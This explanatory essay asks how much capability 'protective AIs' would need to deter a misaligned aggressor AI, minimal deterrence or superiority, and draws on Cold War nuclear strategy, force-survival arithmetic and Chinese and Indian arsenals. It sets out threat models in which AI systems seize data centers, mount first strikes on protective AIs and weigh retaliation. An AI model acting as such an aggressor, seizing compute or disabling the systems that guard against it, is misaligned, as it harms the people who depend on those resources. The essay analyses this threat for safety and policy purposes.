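# How much capability protective AIs need: minimal deterrence or superiority

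## What are protective AIs, and what does it mean to ask how much capability they need?

A protective AI is an AI system, loyal to humanity as a whole, whose task is to stop other AIs from harming people or breaking agreements with them. The idea comes up in discussions of a future with many powerful AI systems, some of them misaligned, meaning their goals differ from those their makers or humanity would want. If developers cannot make every system safe, the safe ones might protect people from the rest. Few people have written directly about how capable protective AIs would need to be, which is a separate question from how to make them loyal.

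Suppose an AI system controls a tenth of the world's compute (the chips, data centers and power used to train and run AI systems). It is considering an attack to seize data centers that hold another twentieth, which would harm the people who rely on them. It will attack if it would gain more that way than by continuing to trade. We call such a system, or a group of systems acting together in this way, an aggressor AI. The question is how much capability protective AIs need to stop it.

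Protective AIs might hold somewhat more than a tenth of the world's compute, enough to defeat an aggressor. Or they might hold a hundredth, hidden from the aggressor, and be able to destroy most of the aggressor's data centers after it attacks. Either force would stop the attack if it worked as intended, but the first is more than ten times the size of the second.

A tenth is a realistic figure, and the AI systems of one large company, acting together, could be the aggressor. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI was using 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute, and Meta owned roughly 10%. It measures compute in equivalents of the Nvidia H100, a standard AI chip. Chipmakers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by then, of which perhaps 16 million were running, so a tenth is something like two million chips.

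The role of protector is harder to fill, because loyalty to humanity as a whole is a demanding requirement. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world*, a forum post, considers whether AIs that do what their operators intend could stop hostile ones. Such AIs would protect everyone only as long as their operators wanted them to. Karnofsky (2022), in *Nearcast based deployment problem analysis*, comes closer to describing AIs that protect humanity as a whole. He imagines that a company, "Magma", gets safe and very powerful AI first, and says it should work with governments to use that AI for "defense/deterrence/hardening". He hopes that Magma's safe systems would attract wide use and plenty of resources, build up a "substantial advantage" over dangerous ones, and keep it. His plan includes both deterrence and an advantage, and the question here is whether deterrence can work without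 the advantage.

### Punishment and denial

In *New Challenges in Cross-Domain Deterrence*, a paper for the research institute RAND, Mallory describes deterrence as persuading an adversary, through the threat of retaliation, that it should expect to lose more than it gains by using force. Deterrence can work by denial or by punishment. Denial makes an attack unlikely to succeed, as when the protective AIs find and patch the holes in the data centers' software before the aggressor can use them. Punishment threatens the aggressor with a loss greater than its gain, even if it takes the data centers.

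A house has both kinds of protection. The computer scientist Boaz Barak, in *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025), recalls a colleague's saying that what keeps burglars away is the alarm and not the lock. A lock works by denial. An alarm leaves the door exactly as easy to force as before, but it brings the police. (Barak was arguing for detecting the misuse of AI models, not for deterring AIs, but the picture carries over.)

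According to Mallory, strategists generally prefer denial where they can achieve it, because punishment requires continuous coercion and denial gives control. But the forum post on the offense-defense balance points out that defensive AIs must obey the law while hostile ones need not, and that an attacker can break the whole defense by winning in any single domain sufficient for takeover, such as computer networks, biology or physical infrastructure. Denial therefore has to hold in every such domain, whereas a punishing force can lose in several as long as enough of it survives to retaliate.

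Because of that proviso, strategists distinguish a first strike from a second strike. A first strike is an opening attack meant to destroy the other side's means of fighting back. In this case, the aggressor disables the protective AIs' data centers before attacking anything else. A second strike is retaliation with whatever survives, perhaps copies of the protective AIs on machines the aggressor never found.

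Minimal deterrence means holding only enough survivable force that an attacker would lose more than it gained. Britain's nuclear arsenal is an example. The UK government's *The UK's nuclear deterrent*, a guide from August 2026, commits the country to "the minimum amount of destructive power" needed to keep its deterrent credible, and puts Russia's available warheads at more than 4,000. The UK government's *Integrated Review of Security, Defence, Development and Foreign Policy 2021* set a ceiling of 260 warheads for Britain, and promised to keep at least one of its four missile submarines on patrol at all times so that no pre-emptive attack could destroy the whole force. Britain is not a pure example, since it also belongs to NATO and is backed by the far larger American arsenal.

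Superiority means having enough more capability than a rival to defeat it, disarm it, or limit the harm it can do. Protective AIs with superiority could shut down an aggressor's data centers in the first hours of a fight, or withstand its attack without losing much that people care about.

The distinction between punishment and denial fits AI badly. The political scientist John Mearsheimer, whom the Atlantic Council (2021) quotes, associates punishment with threats to an opponent's "civilian population and industry" and denial with the battlefield. An AI has no civilian population. It could presumably lose chips, power, copies of itself and progress toward its goals, but its chips serve as both its industry and its army. Destroying an aggressor's data centers would therefore both punish and disarm it. This is an inference from how AI systems run, not something the nuclear strategists considered.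 It also applies to protective AIs, since losing their chips would both punish and disarm them.

### What "capability" runs together

The opening case measured both sides in compute, which was a simplification. "Capability" can mean at least four things, and a side can be ahead on one and behind on another.

Share of compute is the easiest to measure, though the share a company owns can differ from the share it uses. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) explains that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they run on and rent the rest from cloud companies. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that Google owns about a quarter of the world's AI compute and that five American companies together own over 70%. Yet Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, probably used slightly less compute than OpenAI at the end of 2025, about 1.6 million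 H100 equivalents against 1.7 million, with wide margins of error on both. The difference between owning and using compute matters a good deal for deterrence, because an AI that runs on a tenth of the world's compute may lose it all if someone else owns the hardware and turns it off.

Level of skill is how well a system performs the tasks that a conflict would involve, such as finding software flaws, designing equipment or planning several moves ahead. Compute helps raise skill but does not guarantee it. Meta owned more compute at the end of 2025 than OpenAI rented, but in May 2026 Epoch AI still described it as spending heavily to catch up with the leading developers. Optimists about AI often argue from skill alone. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which maps the reasoning of people with opposed views of AI risk, records one such argument, that defensive AIs will be at least as smart as any attacking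 AI, so advanced AIs will keep one another from dominating humanity. Even if defensive AIs were that smart, they might fail to stop the attackers if the attackers had most of the chips or all of the weapons.

Control of physical assets covers factories, power stations, robots, laboratories and weapons. A mediocre system that commands a missile force can threaten more than a brilliant one that can only send messages. But the brilliant system may soon gain control of such assets if it is good at persuading people or breaking into networks.

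Lead in time is how many months or years one side's development is ahead of the other's. In Karnofsky's scenario, Magma has between six months and two years before anyone else is likely to deploy comparable AI. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025. If two developers followed the same path at that pace, one with a six-month lead would have twice the other's computing power, and one with a two-year lead would have sixteen times as much.

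The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein go further and convert everything into time. In their model of a contest between a leading AI and a follower, computing power, material resources and intelligence matter only through three durations: how long the leader takes to prepare an attack, how long the follower takes to prepare a defense, and how far the follower lags behind. The leader wins if

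attack time < lag + defense time.

If we read their sample figures as days, then with an attack time of 30, a lag of 15 and a defense time of 3, the follower is ready on day 18 and survives. In another set, with an attack time of 6 and a lag of 60, the attack is over long before the follower begins.

The conversion shows how strength in one component might make up for a deficit in another. But it also rules out deterrence by punishment, because Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein define an attack as an action that permanently disempowers anyone who has not mounted a defense, so the loser can never retaliate. Their inequality measures what denial requires. A protective AI that falls short of that requirement could still deter an attacker if part of it survived the attack and could do damage, but the model leaves out that possibility.

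### Three possible standards

Minimal deterrence requires the fewest resources. The protective AIs need a force that will survive an attack and can then make the attacker regret it, and this force might be a small fraction of what the aggressor has. In the opening case, the protective AIs had a hundredth of the world's compute and the aggressor had a tenth, though nothing yet shows that a hundredth would be enough.

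A proportional standard ties the protective AIs' resources to the share of the world's resources that humans want to keep. If people want to keep nine-tenths, the protective AIs should hold about nine-tenths, but a small share is enough if people would be content with that. This standard relies on the strategy-stealing assumption, which holds that humans with aligned AI can gain influence as effectively, per unit of resources, as a misaligned AI can.

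Superiority means having a force able to defeat any aggressor, so the capability required depends on who the aggressor might be. If attack and defense take equal amounts of compute, protective AIs need slightly more than a tenth of the world's compute to defeat the single system in the opening case, and more than half to defeat five such systems in alliance. Superiority therefore doesn't always require most of the world's compute, but it does if misaligned AIs are numerous and might combine, or if attacking takes much less compute than defending.

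Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein reverse the opening case by imagining a world where a tenth of all superintelligent AIs are aligned with humanity and act as its "advocates", while the rest pursue their own goals. They judge this safer than a world under one superintelligence with a one-in-ten chance of being aligned, so long as lasting conflict among the AIs is rare. They suggest that humanity may survive if a "critical mass" of the AIs is aligned, and that even a weaker party can have influence in a coalition, as small states do. A tenth would fall short of superiority if the other nine-tenths united, but it might be ample for minimal deterrence. They don't say how large the critical mass must be, and choosing between the two standards largely means deciding that size.

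Superiority and punishment are compatible, since a force that can defeat an aggressor can usually hurt it as well. *Modeling Deterrence by Denial and by Punishment* (Nakao, 2019) presents a formal model in which a defender weaker than its opponent relies on punishment, one of similar strength relies on denial, and a superior one develops both. The dispute is over whether superiority is necessary. Barak's essay, which argues that humanity can survive an unaligned superintelligence, starts with Kim Jong Un, a ruler Barak considers about as misaligned as people get, who has an estimated fifty or more nuclear bombs. The world has survived him so far and is vastly stronger than he is, which counts in favor of superiority. But North Korea has also survived, despite having enemies that are far stronger in every respect, and its bombs look very much like a minimal deterrent against them.

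*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) argues that misalignment and a vast disparity in strength are not enough to guarantee catastrophe. It starts with a world in which humans can impose credible sanctions on a superintelligence. It then removes the sanctions, then the superintelligence's rivals, and finally its long-term stake in humanity's future. If that starting point could exist in practice, protective AIs would not need superiority, only enough capability to serve as the sanction.

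### What a punishing force has to do

A punishing force must be able to do enough harm. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) models bargaining between humans and an AI that does not care about them. In the model, humans stay as well off as they were before AI only if the AI depends on what they supply or if they can do damage that is large relative to what it can produce. The second condition gets harder to meet as the AI becomes more productive, because the same damage is a smaller share of its output.

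The force must also survive a first strike. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that this is impossible in a race to build artificial general intelligence, because whoever first builds an aligned system dominates the others in every domain and leaves them no credible second strike.

For deterrence to work, the aggressor must also believe the threat and care about it. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) doubts that a powerful AI outside human control would weigh costs the way deterrence requires. Even an AI that did might conclude that the protective AIs were bluffing.

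We need to examine these conditions separately because their effects multiply. Suppose the protective AIs threaten to destroy three times what the aggressor would gain, but their force has a 50% chance of surviving the attack and, if it survives, a 50% chance of acting. The aggressor's expected loss is then three-quarters of its gain, so it still benefits from attacking.

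## How did nuclear strategists decide how much retaliatory force was enough?

American strategists did the same kind of multiplication in the 1950s and 1960s to estimate how much of their nuclear force could still hit back after a Soviet surprise attack. Official estimates of how many warheads were enough have ranged from about two hundred to about five thousand. People disagreed about how much damage would deter the Soviet leadership and about whether to count the weapons a country owns or those it could still deliver.

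### What is left after the attack

In *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, the RAND analyst Albert Wohlstetter (1958) argued that deterrence depends on the ability "to strike back in spite of" an attack, and so should be measured by the weapons that would survive. He rejected the view, held by most Western commentators in the late 1950s, that two countries with nuclear weapons would deter each other automatically. A single outdated bomb could destroy many modern jets and missiles on the ground. The United States had sped up its bomber and missile programs after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, and he thought this confused deterring an enemy with matching its ability to strike first. *Nuclear Heuristics* (Zarate and Sokolski, 2009) credits Wohlstetter and his close colleagues with bringing the distinction between first-strike and second-strike capability into nuclear strategy.

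Wohlstetter tested the common view on an example from the journalist Richard Rovere, who had written that if the Russians had ten thousand warheads, with a missile for each, and the Americans had only ten hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers, attacking would still be insane. That is plausible if the ten bombs are sure to reach their targets. But even if the Americans kept each bomber at a separate site, in a shelter that could withstand anything short of falling into the bomb crater, the Russians could send a thousand missiles at each one. Wohlstetter put a bomber's chance of surviving this at about one in a million.

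### Six obstacles

Wohlstetter listed six obstacles, all of which a retaliating force has to overcome. The attacker can study the force in advance and plan the attack around its weakest point. A protective AI would face its own version of most of these obstacles.

A retaliatory force has to operate for years in peacetime at a bearable cost, without accidents or false alarms. Spreading weapons out makes them harder to destroy, but it is expensive. By Wohlstetter's figures, a squadron of heavy bombers with its tankers cost about half a billion dollars over five years, and one Soviet missile costing sixteen million dollars could destroy it if it was unprotected. Even allowing for missiles that failed or missed, the attacker had a cost advantage of about ten to one, so the defender could not protect its force just by adding more bombers.

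A retaliatory force has to survive the attack, and its chances depend on which weapons the enemy uses and where they are launched. Bombers on alert behind a long line of warning radars had a good chance of surviving an attack by enemy bombers, a lower chance against intercontinental missiles, and a poor chance against missiles fired from the sea. Submarines had the best chance because the enemy could not find them.

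Someone next had to decide to retaliate and get the order to the weapons. Reaching submarines and other mobile forces was very difficult because the enemy could jam long-distance radio or destroy the communication centers.

The weapons must also reach enemy territory with enough fuel to complete the mission. Most American bombers of the period could not do this without using overseas bases. Those bases were close to the Soviet Union, which could hit them with 50 to 100 times the explosive power it could deliver across an ocean.

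Retaliatory weapons that reached enemy territory still had to get past fighters and anti-aircraft missiles. Small missiles such as the submarine-launched Polaris were easy to hide but had less room for decoys. A country that had spent heavily on hiding its weapons would also have fewer of them to overwhelm the defenses.

Finally, retaliatory forces must be able to destroy their targets even if the enemy has prepared for an attack. Wohlstetter calculated that five half-megaton weapons could kill half the people in a city of 900,000 that had no shelters. Killing the same share would take about 60 weapons if the city had strong blast shelters, and could take more than a thousand if the shelters were deep in rock.

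Some writers were reassured by this uncertainty because they thought no sane government would gamble on the outcome. Wohlstetter replied that the attacker faces less uncertainty than the defender. The attacker chooses when to strike and knows its own forces, and it is not deterred by the defender's ignorance of how accurate its missiles are.

### Counting delivered weapons

We can shorten the list to three obstacles and write the argument as a formula:

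weapons delivered = weapons owned × chance of surviving × chance of receiving the order × chance of getting through defenses.

The example below uses invented percentages to compare a force of 1,000 weapons at known, exposed bases with a force of 100 well-hidden ones. The hidden force has a lower chance of receiving the order to retaliate, in line with Wohlstetter's worry about submarines.

| | 1,000 exposed weapons | 100 hidden weapons |
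|---|---|---|
| Survive the attack | 5%, leaving 50 | 90%, leaving 90 |
| Receive the order | 90%, leaving 45 | 80%, leaving 72 |
| Get through defenses | 80%, leaving 36 | 80%, leaving about 58 |

The smaller force delivers over 50% more weapons than the exposed one. This result depends heavily on the assumption that 5% of the exposed weapons survive. If 8% survived, the two forces would deliver about the same number, and nobody can measure the survival rate before a war. Doubling the exposed force would also let it deliver more than the smaller force, with 72 weapons delivered, but only if the attacker added no missiles. Wohlstetter's cost figures suggest that the attacker could add missiles more cheaply than the defender could add weapons.

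The spread of outcomes around the average also matters to an attacker. If each hidden weapon has a separate 80% chance of receiving the order, roughly four-fifths of the survivors will almost certainly receive it. But if they all depend on one transmitter that has an 80% chance of surviving, there is a one-in-five chance that no weapon is delivered. The average is 58 in both cases, but a reckless attacker might be willing to gamble on the second.

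The Pentagon made its own version of this calculation in *Recommended FY 1966-1970 Programs for Strategic Offensive Forces*, a December 1964 memorandum from Defense Secretary Robert McNamara to President Johnson. The memorandum listed four rates: the share of weapons on alert, the share of those that survive until launch, the share that work as planned, and the share that penetrate enemy defenses. It estimated that an attack on about 150 Soviet cities would require 540 launchers for Minuteman, a land-based missile kept in underground silos. If the Soviets aimed 300 missiles at those silos and built missile defenses around 15 cities, the requirement rose to 950.

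Counting only the missiles that would survive an attack could reverse a decision about which ones to buy. *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*, written for the 1968 budget, compared the projected ten-year costs of Minuteman and Polaris missiles per thousand pounds of payload (the weight of the warheads and equipment they carry).

| Cost per thousand pounds of payload | Minuteman II | Polaris A-3 |
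|---|---|---|
| In the inventory | $4.5 million | $14.2 million |
| On alert and reliable | $6.2 million | $31.8 million |
| Surviving a light Soviet attack | $6.9 million | $31.8 million |
| Surviving a heavy Soviet attack | $62.0 million | $31.8 million |

Minuteman cost less than a third as much as Polaris to own, but after a heavy attack, each surviving pound of Minuteman would have cost almost twice as much as a surviving pound of Polaris. The tenfold rise in Minuteman's cost, from $6.2 million to $62 million, implies that planners expected such an attack to destroy nine-tenths of the Minuteman force. Polaris's cost stayed the same because they expected the submarines at sea to survive.

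### The Navy's finite deterrence

Admiral Arleigh Burke, who headed the US Navy from 1955 to 1961, wanted to rest deterrence mainly on those submarines. *How Much is Enough?* (Burr 2009), a collection of declassified documents, traces the proposal. The Navy called it "finite deterrence" because it threatened a finite list of Soviet cities, industries and government centers, and left out the much longer list of military bases the Air Force wanted to hit. A 1957 Navy report argued that even ten delivered weapons would cause "fully a quarter as many casualties as the first hundred".

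In early 1960 officials told Maurice Stans, President Eisenhower's budget director, that Polaris could destroy 232 targets and that this was enough to destroy all of Russia. Stans asked why the country then needed its other missiles, its bombers and its overseas bases. He said he was told that this was "someone else's problem".

According to Brookings' *How Much Was Enough?*, a survey of official estimates, Burke wanted 45 submarines, with 29 always deployed, so that enough warheads would survive a Soviet attack to hit 232 targets. Each submarine carried sixteen missiles, so the 29 deployed would carry 464, twice the number of targets. Fifteen submarines could have carried one missile per target. Even the minimal force was about three times that size because Burke allowed for submarines in port and for losses.

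Burke's second argument was about crises. A government whose weapons are on known airfields may feel it has to use them before it loses them, while one whose weapons are hidden at sea can wait to find out what has happened. Burke thought "hair trigger" forces could start a war that nobody would otherwise have fought.

The Air Force hated minimum deterrence. General David Burchinal, one of its planners, called it an invitation to Soviet aggression against America's allies, because a force that could only avenge an attack on the United States would do little to protect them. McNamara rejected it on similar grounds in September 1961, adding that the United States needed to be able to hit the Soviet forces left after a first attack. The argument for such counterforce targeting is part of the case for superiority. McNamara still bought 41 Polaris submarines, close to Burke's number, and eventually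 added 1,000 Minuteman missiles.

### Assured destruction

By 1964, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara needed a reason to stop buying more nuclear forces. In his memorandum to President Johnson, he set the goal of "assured destruction", the ability to destroy the Soviet Union and China as viable societies "even after a well planned and executed surprise attack on our forces". He conceded that the question of how much damage would deter an attack "cannot be answered precisely", but wrote that it seemed reasonable to assume that killing about 25% of the Soviet population and destroying more than two-thirds of Soviet industry would be intolerable to any industrialized nation.

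Alain Enthoven and K. Wayne Smith, who worked in the Pentagon office that did these calculations, later gave the standard as 20% to 25% of the population and 50% of industry. The State Department's *Editorial Note* on their 1971 book quotes them as calling it a "judgment" that McNamara reached and that the president, Congress and apparently the public accepted.

The Pentagon also estimated what different numbers of one-megaton warheads would do if they reached Soviet cities. These are the figures in the 1964 memorandum, for a Soviet population with little protection from fallout:

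| Warheads delivered | Population killed | Industry destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 11% | 50% |
| 200 | 19% | 65% |
| 400 | 28% | 74% |
| 800 | 39% | 77% |
| 1,200 | 45% | 79% |
| 1,600 | 49% | 80% |

The first hundred warheads destroy half of Soviet industry, and the last four hundred in the table destroy another 1%. The gains shrink because planners aim at the largest cities first, so each additional warhead falls on a smaller place. After about 850 warheads, the targets are towns of fewer than 20,000 people. Enthoven and Smith's own table starts higher but flattens in the same way. There, 100 warheads kill 15% of the population and destroy 59% of industry, while 200 kill 21% and destroy 72%.

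By Enthoven and Smith's figures, 200 delivered warheads were just enough to meet the lower end of their standard. By the 1964 figures, the stricter standard required between 200 and 400. The Soviets could have raised the number needed by building fallout shelters nationwide, which would have cut the share of the population killed by 400 warheads from 28% to 21%.

Most of this standard looks like a budgeting rule rather than a finding about what deters. The memorandum said that once the United States could inflict this much damage, any further offensive weapons had to be justified by how well they limited damage to the United States. McNamara used the rule to argue against a new bomber that the Air Force wanted, which would cost $8.9 billion to $11.5 billion for 200 aircraft. By the memorandum's estimates, Minuteman missiles alone could meet the standard for $2.6 billion, and B-52 bombers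 with a new missile could meet it for $1.8 billion. Even after a Soviet first strike, the missiles already authorized could kill 105 million people, over 40% of the Soviet population. Adding the bombers would have increased the industrial damage by a percentage point or two.

The percentages also match the concentration of Soviet people and industry rather closely. The country's 150 largest cities held about 27% of its people and 69% of its industry, and the memorandum used an attack on about 150 cities to compare weapons. This suggests (though the memorandum doesn't say so) that planners set the standard near the point where further damage became expensive. That is a sensible point to stop spending, but it would have been the same whether Soviet leaders were timid or reckless.

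McNamara was also aiming for a safe margin, not a minimum. In his 1967 speech *Mutual Deterrence*, he said that planners must assume "a worst plausible case" about an enemy's capabilities and intentions. His standard was therefore the amount of force he was confident would be enough, though much less might have worked.

The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 is some evidence that even a small retaliatory force can deter an attack. The Air Force could not guarantee that an air strike would destroy every Soviet missile in Cuba, and Burr writes that the chance of even one surviving was enough to deter the United States from attacking. But Wohlstetter pointed out that the Soviet Union lost more than 20 million people in the Second World War and recovered well. He thought its leaders might accept a terrible risk if holding back looked worse, for example if they expected to be attacked anyway. Both could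 be right, since the loss a government will accept depends on what it expects to happen if it does nothing.

Officials never settled on a number. Brookings lists Burke's 232 warheads, "a few hundred" missiles from General Maxwell Taylor in 1960, McNamara's 400 megatons, 1,000 warheads from the former defense secretary Harold Brown in 1990, and about 5,000 from a later report for the military's Strategic Command. These estimates differ by a factor of twenty, which shows that no one had found out how much damage deters. McNamara himself wrote in 1986 that five hundred warheads or fewer were sufficient, roughly the Navy's estimate before he took office. The diminishing returns were real, but they described the damage that additional warheads would do to cities.

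### Small arsenals in China and India

For decades, China kept the kind of small nuclear force that the United States had rejected. It tested its first bomb in 1964, promised never to use nuclear weapons first, and into the 2000s had only about twenty missiles that could reach all of the continental United States. These missiles used liquid fuel, took hours to prepare, and sat in fixed silos with their warheads stored separately.

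It was doubtful from the start that any of China's nuclear force would have survived an American attack. McNamara's memorandum for the 1968 budget mentioned one Chinese submarine that might soon carry ballistic missiles. It would have needed 40 to 45 days to reach the United States, giving the American navy ample time to sink it. Of China's nearly 300 bombers that could carry nuclear weapons, only 15 had a range of more than 600 miles.

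Yet even a shaky force can deter an enemy that is unwilling to lose a single city. Suppose an attacker has a 90% chance of destroying each of twenty missiles, and that the chances are independent. The chance that at least one missile survives is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. If the attacker improves to 99% per missile, the chance falls to 18%. A government might well be deterred by an 18% chance of losing a city, but the threat has become much weaker without China giving up a single missile. (The numbers are again only illustrative, and a surviving missile would still have had to receive an order and work.)

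India has followed a similar policy. Its official doctrine, from 2003, calls for a "credible minimum deterrent" that India would use only in retaliation for a nuclear attack, and promises that the retaliation would be massive. It makes one exception, keeping the option of a nuclear response to a major biological or chemical attack. Vision IAS's *Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) Yearbook 2026 Released* (2026), a summary for students, reports the institute's estimate that India has 190 warheads, 12 of them on missiles. Keeping most of the warheads in storage makes accidents less likely, but India would have to fit them to missiles before it could retaliate with most of its force.

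India has not tried to match China, which has more than three times as many warheads. SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) describes an Indian program increasingly focused instead on missiles that can reach targets throughout China. It also describes India's May 2025 strikes on Pakistani air and missile bases that probably had nuclear roles. Pakistan's small arsenal of about 170 warheads did not prevent the attack, but both governments then took steps to avoid escalation, so nuclear weapons may have limited the fighting.

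### Is China still practicing minimal deterrence?

SIPRI estimates that China had about 620 warheads in January 2026 and was expanding its arsenal faster than any other country. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026), in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, estimate about 600, with more in production. Zhang (2026), in *China’s Nuclear Buildup*, says that the arsenal has more than doubled since 2019 and that the US Defense Department expects it to pass 1,000 warheads by 2030. China has also loaded hundreds of missiles into three large silo fields in the north of the country.

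Many people in Washington think China has given up minimal deterrence and is racing for parity with the United States. In 2022, the head of US Strategic Command told Congress that China's nuclear expansion was "inconsistent with a minimum deterrent posture" and that China could now carry out any coercive nuclear strategy (testimony reprinted by NIPP, an American defense research institute, 2022). *China's military buildup makes US increasingly vulnerable, DOD says* (Noury, 2025) reports that the Pentagon's latest annual review of the Chinese military called its recent build-up "historic".

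Zhang finds a different explanation in Chinese sources. China's leaders have always sized their nuclear force according to whom they saw as their main adversary, and they built the force they had in the 1980s against the Soviet Union. On this reading, they are now applying the same strategy to a new adversary.

The formula for delivered weapons shows how an arsenal can more than double while its purpose stays the same. Suppose China wants to be able to deliver 50 warheads. If half its force would survive an attack, 80% of the survivors would receive the order to launch, and half of those would get through, it needs 250. Now suppose that better American missiles cut survival to a quarter, and better missile defenses cut the share getting through to 40%. China then needs 625 warheads to deliver the same 50. I chose these rates to produce totals close to the real ones, so they aren't evidence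 of what Chinese planners believe.

The silos are harder to interpret. Satellites can see them, so they are an odd choice for a country that mainly wants to hide its weapons. But an attacker has to use at least one warhead on each silo it wants to destroy, so hundreds of silos would use up a large part of a first strike. SIPRI's comparisons are also ambiguous. China could have at least as many intercontinental missiles as Russia or the United States by around 2030, which looks like parity, but 1,000 warheads would still be only about a quarter of either country's stockpile.

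In *Untangling the Nuclear Knot*, Zhao (2026) attributes the US–Chinese nuclear relationship more to widening gaps in perception than to deliberate design on either side. If so, asking which plan China is following may be slightly the wrong question. The warhead count fits a country restoring its ability to retaliate or one partway to something larger. A build-up that leveled off once China could absorb an attack and still retaliate would favor Zhang's reading. If the build-up continued well beyond that point while American forces and defenses stayed the same, survivability would no longer explain it.

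## Why did others seek nuclear superiority, and what did it bring?

The United States and the Soviet Union could each have stopped at a force just large enough to retaliate, as China did for decades, but both kept building. Milne's dissertation *Hope Springs Eternal* (2017), which uses archival evidence about both governments, found that the technology for a lasting stalemate existed by the early to mid-1960s, but that neither side ever firmly concluded the stalemate would last. Each kept looking for a way out of it by adding weapons or changing its strategy.

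### What superiority was meant to do

Some advocates of superiority started from the same facts as advocates of a small, secure force. In February 1959 John Loosbrock, the editor of *Air Force* magazine, reprinted Wohlstetter's essay on the balance of terror with a preface attacking the theory of "minimum deterrence", which held that if 500 hydrogen bombs could devastate the Soviet Union, it hardly mattered whether the Soviets could deliver 5,000. Loosbrock argued that deterrent strength had to be "overwhelming", not "marginal", because a surprise attack might leave so few American bombers that they could no longer affect the outcome of the war, however many Soviets they killed in revenge.

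Wohlstetter's essay doesn't support that conclusion, since his own cost figures made more bombers at exposed bases a bad purchase. The two men were also asking different things of the survivors. Loosbrock wanted them to be able to strike back decisively, which takes far more than making the attack a bad bargain. (He also had a budget to defend. His one stated disagreement with Wohlstetter was over conventional forces, which he thought the country could only buy by cutting its bombers and missiles.)

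Still, a large force does insure against mistakes. Suppose planners need 100 weapons left after an attack and expect half their force to survive, so they buy 200. If only a quarter survive, they have 50 left. A force of 400 would have left them the 100 they needed. The extra weapons don't help, though, if the enemy can block every launch order at once.

*Counterforce and Damage-Limiting Capability in Central War, 1970* (Hoffman, Averch et al., 1963), a secret RAND report for the Air Force, gave fuller reasons for wanting superiority. One was America's promise to defend Western Europe. If the Soviet army invaded West Germany and the United States destroyed Soviet cities in return, the Soviets could destroy American cities. Hoffman and colleagues thought such a threat could deter only acts that left the United States with nothing to lose. If the United States could first destroy most of the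 Soviet weapons, it would suffer less damage by keeping its promise, and the Soviets would have more reason to believe the promise. Protective AIs face a similar problem whenever they threaten to retaliate for harm to humans rather than to themselves.

The same reasoning applied to crises over places such as Cuba and Berlin. Hoffman and colleagues thought the United States would rarely need to threaten nuclear war openly. If American troops blocked a Soviet move, the Soviets would have to back down or escalate, and American superiority would make escalation more dangerous for them.

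Superiority was also supposed to save lives if deterrence failed. Hoffman and colleagues thought that if a large nuclear war broke out around 1970, the United States would quite probably have started it, as a last resort in a crisis or a limited war that had got out of control. They expected the Soviets to be unable to destroy enough American weapons to make a Soviet first strike worthwhile. On that view, the number of American deaths would depend partly on how many Soviet missiles the United States could destroy before launch.

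### Counterforce and damage limitation

Counterforce attacks aim at the enemy's weapons and command systems. They are one way to pursue damage limitation, the goal of reducing harm to one's own country. A country can also shoot down missiles and bombers, build shelters, or spare the enemy's cities at first and threaten to destroy them if its own cities are attacked.

Counterforce has diminishing returns. In his memoir *Thinking About America's Defense*, Kent (2008) recalls arguing with another Air Force general who wanted to aim two warheads at every Soviet missile silo. The other general claimed that each warhead had a 90% chance of destroying its silo. Kent replied that this ruined the case for a second warhead, because it would raise the chance of success only from 90% to 99%. Kent's team assumed a 60% chance, in which case a second warhead would raise it to 84%.

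Timing is a harder problem. Alain Enthoven, whose Pentagon office did many of these calculations, argued that because the United States would not strike first, most Soviet missiles would have left their silos before any American warhead arrived. Kent answered that one warhead per silo was worth having even if only a fifth of the silos were still full, and Enthoven agreed. But the weapons are clearly most useful to whoever shoots first, which is why Hoffman and colleagues analyzed an American first strike. A rival cannot easily tell a force designed to limit damage from one designed for a surprise attack.

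### Could the United States have stayed ahead?

Hoffman and colleagues tested American superiority against three forces that the Soviet Union might have by 1970. They assumed that Soviet spending on these forces would stay at about $11 billion a year in two cases and grow by 5% a year in the third.

| | Slow modernization | More hardened silos | Designed to survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-range missiles at unprotected sites | 260 | 260 | 0 |
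| In hardened silos | 420 | 660 | 0 |
| In very hard silos or on barges | 0 | 0 | 880 |
| On submarines | 419 | 419 | 494 |
| Result of an American first strike | Planned forces destroy a large fraction of the land-based missiles | Planned forces fall short, but improved ones could greatly reduce the threat | Most of the mobile and hidden missiles survive |

Even in the easiest case, the United States could destroy most of the land-based missiles and still face terrible losses from submarines, so it would need several kinds of protection working together. Hoffman and colleagues estimated the five-year costs at $13 billion for an effective missile defense, $9 billion for better fallout shelters, and $2 billion to $10 billion for airborne defenses against submarine-launched missiles. They believed the whole program could fit within roughly the existing level of spending, though they called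 that estimate crude.

The Soviet force with more hardened silos raised a second difficulty. American missiles would arrive well before American bombers, and in between the Soviets could fire whatever they had left. Even with improved American forces and defenses, those remaining weapons could have killed almost 60 million Americans. Hoffman and colleagues suggested filling the gap with a thermonuclear land mine, which nobody had built. A missile would deliver it near the silos to keep the Soviets from launching until the bombers arrived.

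They concluded that the pursuit of superiority was "not inevitably doomed to failure", provided the Soviets did not build the force designed to survive. They thought the Soviets were unlikely to build it by 1970, but conceded that neither technology nor money would prevent it, so they advised against committing the United States to superiority indefinitely. They wrote that the United States might have managed without superiority in past crises, but that they knew of no evidence to prove this. This puts the burden of proof on those who doubt that superiority was necessary, although they had no evidence that it was necessary either.

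The RAND team had fixed Soviet budgets in advance. Kent, who had commented on a draft of their report, spent much of 1964 leading a Pentagon study that let the Soviets respond. His team drew circles around the most populous places in the United States, each with a radius of about five miles, to cover roughly the area one megaton would destroy. The imagined Soviet planners aimed their missiles where they would do the most harm, and changed their aim whenever the Americans added a defense. The team then divided the American budget so that the last dollar spent on each kind of protection saved the same number of people.

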